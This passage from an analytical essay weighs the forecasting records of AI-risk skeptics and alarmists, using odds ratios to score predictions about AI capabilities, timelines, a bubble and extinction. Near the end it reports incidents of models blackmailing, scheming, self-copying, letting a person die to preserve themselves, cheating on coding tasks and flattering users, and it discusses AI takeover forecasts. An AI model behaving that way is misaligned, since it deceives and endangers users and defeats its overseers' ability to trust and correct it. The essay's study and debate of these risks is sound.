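Researchers would still have to decide which technologies resemble AI. In a discussion of the forum post *The technology bucket error*, one writer doubted that AI should be an exception to the general rule that technology is good. Another replied that the rule depends partly on whether "technology" includes weapons. *Memetic Judo #1* gives the AI researcher Connor Leahy's argument that the damage the most powerful technologies can do grows over time. A sword can kill a few people and a nuclear arsenal can destroy many cities, so the safety of older inventions may be weak evidence that the newest ones are safe.

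### How low to start

Suppose someone did compile a fair sample of 30 independent predictions of catastrophe that people could have seen come true, and all 30 had failed. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of such predictions could still be right, which is as high as the AI risk Mueller calls extravagant. With 300 failures the limit would fall to 1%, but even a 1% chance of a large enough disaster could justify expensive precautions.

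The record of failed predictions is a reason to start with a low estimate, but evidence about the particular danger can raise it. If someone starts at 1% and finds evidence that is 20 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, the estimate should rise to about 17%. Ehrlich's mistake about food can affect the starting figure, but it can't show whether the new evidence is sound.

Confident forecasts of catastrophe by a given date deserve more suspicion than forecasts that give it a low probability. Morgenthau and Ehrlich were both sure that disaster was coming and nobody could prevent it, and von Foerster's group even named the day. When someone now gives a catastrophe a 90% chance by a certain year, listeners have good reason to think the figure is too high. They have much less reason to reject a forecast of 2%, because none of these failures shows that such forecasts come true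 less than 2% of the time.

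## The records of AI risk skeptics and alarmists

Both sides of the argument over AI risk make four kinds of claim: what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, what lesser harm it will cause, and whether it will cause a catastrophe. Someone can be right about one of these and wrong about another. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that AI will soon match people at everything, but wants society to work much harder on making it safe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run the AI company Mechanize, expect AIs that can sometimes resist human control, but think people will correct the faults along the way. All four are skeptics, but Marcus disagrees with the alarmists mainly about timing, while the other three disagree with them about danger.

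### What AI would be able to do

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and runs a public relations firm, may be the most widely cited sceptic of AI's abilities. In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI was at or near its peak and could do little more than it was already doing. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (2026) reports that, by almost every measure, AI instead improved faster from 2024 to 2026 than in the two years before. A model as capable as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what GPT-4 cost at its release.

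In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the software engineer Dan Luu checked a longer list of Zitron's claims about AI and the companies that sell it, and found that nearly all of those with a clear outcome had failed. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reprints some of the list.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| **Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024)** | Its revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
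| **Google's forecast of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 is so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job** | Gemini had 750 million |
| **The coding company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion** | It sold for $60 billion |
| **The AI bubble will burst by the end of June 2026** | It did not |

Zitron's reasons were also wrong. He argued in 2024 that models would never make things up less often than they already did. Luu replies that even then, programmers could reduce errors by having a model rewrite its code until the tests passed.

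Zitron's score depends on how confident he was, but he gave no probabilities. Luu reads the wording of several predictions as implying at least 99.9999% confidence. If that is right, a single failed prediction favours a forecaster who said 50% over Zitron by 500,000 to 1. If Zitron's insults meant only 90% confidence, the ratio is 5 to 1. Four independent failures at 90% would still multiply to 625 to 1, but Zitron's predictions are far from independent because they all rest on the same low opinion of AI.

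Luu chose which of Zitron's predictions to include by asking ChatGPT for a list that favoured neither hits nor misses and then reading the original posts. A Reddit user had already posted a list of Zitron's failures, but Luu suspected it might be biased. That list included a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money, and it raised more money. Luu left that prediction out because it could hardly fail.

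Near-certain forecasts can make an average score misleading. Suppose someone makes ten confident forecasts and all ten fail, for an average Brier score close to 1, the worst possible. If he adds 990 truisms at 99.99% each, his average falls to about 0.01 and he looks like an excellent forecaster. A reassurer's average improves in the same way with each year that passes without a catastrophe.

The audit has weaknesses, since Luu alone judged every claim, plainly disliked the material, and expects the post to contain errors. But Luu has also been critical of AI's promoters. In an earlier review of futurists, Luu found that only 7% of a set of Ray Kurzweil's predictions had come true, while Kurzweil's admirers claimed 86%.

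Marcus's record is harder to judge because he mixes descriptions with forecasts. In the summer of 2025 he listed things language models did badly, such as telling the time, following the rules of chess and judging how likely their own beliefs were to be true. He was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which they truly worked without human help. That description was soon out of date. A year later, Luu needed only minutes of human effort to have AI write a text-searching engine, with its own compiler, that might have cost over a million dollars to build before language models. Luu adds that progress in mathematics and the sciences has been very rapid. But Marcus also forecast that nobody would solve all the problems on his list within 24 to 36 months, and that period doesn't end until 2027 or 2028.

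People who worried about AI early have a better record on its abilities. Matthews complained in a 2015 article that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, were being distracted by a technology that didn't exist. He now says he was obviously wrong and trusts those people much more. He cites Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose forecasts for 2025 were very accurate except that they underestimated how much AI companies would earn. He also cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, who predicted in 2024 that the industry would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Spending is on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

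Matthews chose these examples after seeing who had been right, so they can't show how often the whole group is right. He also links to a case where an earlier circle of futurists, the Extropians, did badly. Still, someone who had trusted the early worriers about AI's abilities since 2015 would have done much better than someone who had trusted their critics, including Matthews.

### By when

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the alarmed side's best-known dated forecast. In its scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings it then kills almost everyone. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. They therefore gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence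 will favour someone who called that impossible, but by less than 2 to 1.

The scenario also made many smaller predictions about 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these with the outcomes. They found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. They had expected the best score on a test of programming skill to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than they expected, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

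The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions, and some of its choices affect the result. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% of the forecast pace in February. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in the team's intended forecast but only 66% of the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. A fair scorer would use the graph that readers saw. By any of these figures, the outcome was closer to *AI 2027* than to Zitron's standstill, which would be a pace of zero.

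Since then the group, now called the AI Futures Project, has moved its dates in both directions.

| Published | Change |
|---|---|
| **December 2025** | AI will fully automate coding 3 to 5 years later than the group's earlier model implied |
| **April 2026** | Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| **August 2026** | Slightly earlier again |
| **November 2026** | A "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 |

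*AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) reports the first change, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) report the next two. Honest forecasters should move their forecasts in both directions, though critics may see only a moving deadline. If everyone could tell which way a forecast would move next, the forecaster should have moved it already. The size of the changes is more worrying for anyone who has to make plans.

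Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the last and largest change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, where they brought forward their date for a superhuman AI researcher. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They moved the date mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the group's boldest forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November. If METR is right, this favours anyone who had given it a 40% chance over that forecast by at least 10 to 1. So the people whom Marcus accuses of hype have recently underestimated AI progress.

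METR would not have been surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the historical pace, and others read the evidence more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also writes that past failures of prediction aren't what matters. That is sensible for someone preparing for 2027, but the earlier predictions are relevant to how much to trust the latest date.

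A clearer test will come at the end of 2027. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that by then AI will be better than top human experts at virtually everything, including all office work. Marcus has not stated a probability, but suppose he would say 5%. Compared with someone who said 50%, the evidence will favour him by 1.9 to 1 if such AI has not arrived, and count against him by 10 to 1 if it has.

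Some earlier deadlines have passed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from AI that would improve itself out of control. If Newport remembers correctly, that forecast failed. But he doesn't name the engineer, and Marcus, who quotes another writer's view that the doomers' predictions have failed "nearly without exception", lists no dated failures. That view may be true of the loudest doomers, but it can't be checked without a list that also includes people like Cotra and Wildeford.

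### Lesser harms and crying wolf

The usual roles reverse on financial harm, where Zitron warns of a crash and AI's promoters offer reassurance. Writing in *Premium* in November, Zitron (2026) complained that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". Anyone who warns of a rare disaster could make the same complaint.

Whether the absence of a crash should count against someone who warned of one depends on what they said. If Zitron had given a crash a 20% chance in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, three years without one would count against him by only about 2 to 1. But he said that the bubble would burst no later than the second quarter of 2026. *AI Bubble 2027* (Zitron, 2025) defines the bursting as big technology companies pulling back, investment drying up and AI companies withering because they can't raise money. In March 2026 OpenAI announced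 that it had raised $122 billion.

A crash may still come. One reader Tsai quotes thinks customers will switch to cheaper models and that surplus data centres could cause a wider economic crisis. If that happens in 2028, Zitron will deserve some credit for warning of it, but his 2026 deadline will still have been wrong. Luu adds that a crash would not undo what AI can already do, so it would not make Zitron's claims about its abilities correct.

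Sceptics in turn accuse the alarmists of raising false alarms about earlier models. They often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced misinformation, rather than extinction. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, so the warning was wrong about that model, but it looks better as a warning about where the technology was heading. Marcus lists misinformation, cybercrime and fake pornography among the problems that language models cause today, and thinks these problems get too little attention.

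In March 2023, an open letter asked companies to pause for at least six months before training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Companies trained such models and no catastrophe followed, but the letter hadn't predicted that the next model would cause one. Its signatories wanted a precaution, which the cost-loss rule can justify even when disaster is unlikely. They could still have been wrong about how likely disaster was, or about whether a pause would help.

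The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said in 2024 that people were starting to discount the warnings because new systems kept coming out without ending the world. How much to discount a warning depends on the risk the warner attached to each release. Suppose ten new models have come out safely. A complete sceptic, who saw no chance of catastrophe, gave that outcome a probability about 1.1 times as high as someone who gave each model a 1% chance of causing one, and about 9 times as high as someone who gave each a 20% chance.

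Marcus fears that false alarms will lead people to ignore a real one, but he thinks the alarmists have also done something worse. He argues that by insisting the technology was about to change everything, they gave AI companies free publicity, helped to make them rich and convinced governments that they needed it. Warnings about dams and ozone may prevent the disasters they predict, but if Marcus is right, warnings about AI have brought the danger closer. If a catastrophe followed, the alarmists' predictions would prove correct even though they had helped to cause it.

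People also doubt the warners because of how they behave. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, accepts that they are sincere but finds them strangely calm. He says he would be out of his mind if he thought humanity had a 10% to 50% chance of dying out next year, while they write careful posts with charts. Calmness may explain why people don't believe a forecaster, but it has little bearing on whether the forecast is accurate, since an engineer who expects a dam to burst can also report it calmly.

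### What quiet time does to the stated risks

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that others give 20% or far more. In November the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year AI acting against human wishes will stop people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved, or caught up in the resulting wars and plagues.

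If nothing happens, these forecasts lose credibility at very different rates. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly, so each quiet year reduces his forecast's weight by about 1% relative to a forecast of almost no risk. Shlegeris's forecast loses a fifth of its weight after one quiet year.

| Forecast | Odds against it after one quiet year | Odds against it if the whole period is quiet |
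|---|---|---|
| **10% within ten years (Hubinger)** | 1.01 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 |
| **20% within one year (Shlegeris)** | 1.25 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| **90% within ten years (invented)** | 1.26 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| **25%, with no date (Amodei)** | Cannot be calculated | The period never ends |

The odds compare each forecast with an estimate close to zero, and the first and third rows spread the risk evenly over the ten years. If no catastrophe has happened by 2036, someone who started with equal confidence in Hubinger's figure and the complete sceptic's should still be 47% confident in Hubinger's. If they had compared the 90% forecast with the sceptic's instead, their confidence in it should have fallen to 9%.

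Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so the table shows the minimum that time without a catastrophe could count against his forecast. If he meant 30%, the ten-year ratio would be 1.4 to 1. By early December 2026, his forecast was three months old and Shlegeris's was less than one month old, so neither had a meaningful track record.

The last row comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", as Windows Central reports. He named no date, so quiet years cannot count against his forecast unless he says when he expects to know the outcome. Paul Christiano, another well-known safety researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. But "potential" could mean 5% or 50%. A quiet year would count against a 5% forecast by 1.05 to 1 and against a 50% forecast by 2 to 1.

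Shlegeris's forecast has an advantage over Hubinger's because people could see it proved right as well as wrong. Much of what Shlegeris describes, such as major wars and released bioweapons, would leave survivors, whereas nobody would be left to give Hubinger credit if AI killed everyone.

### When exposure began

A forecast that stronger AI will kill everyone can't be tested against years in which AI was too weak to do so. Nairobi Law Monthly reports that Hubinger called the risk from the models that existed in September 2026 "low". He expects the danger to come from later systems that may improve themselves, so his 10% probably isn't spread evenly over the decade.

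If Hubinger places all the danger in the last five years of his forecast and nothing has happened by 2031, he will have lost no credibility, and he should still give the remaining five years a 10% chance of extinction. If he spread the risk evenly, he should by then have lowered the figure for those years to about 5%. Someone who reads his forecast in 2031 will need to know which he meant.

It is fair to defend old warnings on the grounds that AI systems were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, but without a limit, that defence could excuse a warning however many years pass safely. People who issue warnings should say in advance what kind of system would put them to the test. The AI Futures Project has come close to doing so by defining its milestones. If companies prefer AI to the best human researchers by 2028 and everyone is alive and well in 2040, the group won't be able to argue that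 the systems were too weak.

Barnett and colleagues point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, as OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. That is good evidence about models of that strength. But if years of experience with weak AI can't refute the alarmists' warnings about strong AI, they can't establish the sceptics' view that it will be safe either.

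Short forecasts like Shlegeris's combine a prediction about when AI will reach some level with one about how dangerous it will then be, so a year without disaster means little until we know whether that AI arrived. Suppose someone puts the chance of a disaster within a year at 20%, because they give superhuman AI researchers a 50% chance of arriving in that time and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that year if they do. A sceptic agrees about the 50% but thinks they would be harmless. If they haven't arrived after a year, we learn nothing about who is right about the danger, though both people may have been too hasty about the date. If they have arrived and there has been no disaster, the evidence favours the sceptic by 1 to 0.6, or about 1.7 to 1.

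### Whether the theory of doom can be tested

The skeptics' best argument is that the case for doom makes no predictions anyone can check until it is too late. Barnett and colleagues make this argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that today's training methods give AIs strange goals their makers didn't intend, and that AIs with such goals will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The book's title is a conditional forecast with no date, so it can't be proved wrong until someone builds such an AI.

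Barnett and colleagues ask for predictions about existing AI systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them friendly, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along. When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that its makers trained it to seem nice. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings biscuits to the office plans to poison everyone. They argue that people could share biscuits for many reasons, but it is reasonable to assume kindness without specific evidence of a murder plot.

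These skeptics have an interest in the outcome, since critics say their company's work will destroy the world. They also call the theory unfalsifiable, yet they write that it would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, and they count the rarity of such plots against it. That rarity is evidence against the theory only if it predicts plots from today's AIs and not just from much stronger ones, and in that case the theory is testable.

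One reader of the essay replied that some arguments about AI have to rest on logic, because there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behaviour only in very capable systems. The reader also complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial. Logic can justify concern about something that hasn't happened yet, but it is a weaker basis for the near-certainty in the book's title, because each step of a long argument could be wrong. Five independent steps that are each 90% likely to be right have only a 59% chance of all being right.

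Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems. In an online appendix they list six kinds of incident that they think look just like what their theory predicts:

- One of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4, blackmailed people, schemed and wrote self-copying programs.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Another Claude model regularly cheated on coding tasks.
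- The chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that none of this is alien, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. They add that such behaviour is rare. Another reader thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

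Whether the incidents partly confirm the theory depends on how likely they were if it is false. Suppose that, if the theory is true, there was a 90% chance of seeing incidents like these by 2025. Someone who thought AI would be easy to make nice might have given 20%, so the incidents favour the theory over that view by 4.5 to 1. But Barnett and colleagues expect faults to appear and people to fix them. If they would have given 80%, the incidents favour Yudkowsky and Soares over them by only 1.1 to 1. The incidents therefore clearly count against the view that there would be no trouble, but they barely help in deciding between doom and gradual repair.

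These percentages are guesses, and neither side wrote down its own beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares also picked the six kinds of incident because they fitted the theory. To measure how far the incidents support it, researchers would need to know how often models misbehave in ordinary use and what rate each side expected.

A better test would be whether misbehaviour becomes rarer as models grow more capable. Suppose Barnett and colleagues give a 95% chance that it will over the next two years, and Yudkowsky and Soares give 80% because they think AIs may learn to seem well behaved. If it becomes rarer, the evidence favours the sceptics by 1.2 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the alarmists by 4 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is then testable, but in the same lopsided way as the warner's forecast about the dam. Its believers should expect the evidence to count slightly against them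 most of the time, and they should admit it when it does, because anyone who counts bad behaviour as evidence for the theory has to count good behaviour as at least slight evidence against it.

### From ability to danger

The alarmists' best argument is that the sceptics have repeatedly misjudged what AI could do. Because of this, Matthews now listens to people he once dismissed, though he still doubts some of the alarmists' predictions, such as robot factories in the desert any time soon. Many readers will want to go further and conclude that people who were right about AI's progress are probably right about extinction.

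Suppose an onlooker in 2023 considers three views: AI will advance quickly and is likely to kill everyone, AI will advance quickly but people can keep it safe, and AI will stall. By 2026 the onlooker has seen progress that was four times as likely under either of the first two views as under the third. This progress is evidence against the view that AI will stall, but it doesn't help the onlooker choose between the other two.

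| View | Confidence in 2023 | Confidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast and deadly** | 10% | 18% |
| **Fast but manageable** | 30% | 55% |
| **Stalled** | 60% | 27% |

The onlooker should be nearly twice as worried as before. But the second view has become more likely by the same factor as the first, so it is still three times as likely as the first. Zitron's errors count against the third view, not against Barnett and colleagues, who hold something like the second.

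Correct forecasts of AI's abilities would be stronger evidence that a forecaster is right about its dangers if both forecasts came from the same theory, but mostly they don't. The AI Futures Project forecasts progress by extending trends in coding, computing power and revenue, none of which shows what goals an AI will have. Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about the goals AIs will have, but it didn't help them foresee how the technology would develop, if Barnett and colleagues are right.

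Past predictions about AI do give some evidence of judgement. People who took AI seriously in 2015 followed an argument to a strange conclusion that most experts ignored, and that conclusion turned out to be largely correct. They deserve a careful hearing when they say the same technology could kill everyone. Zitron's readers have less reason to trust him if he tells them it couldn't. Marcus shares some of Zitron's doubts about AI's abilities but still wants society to prepare for the danger, because even ten or twenty years would not be long.
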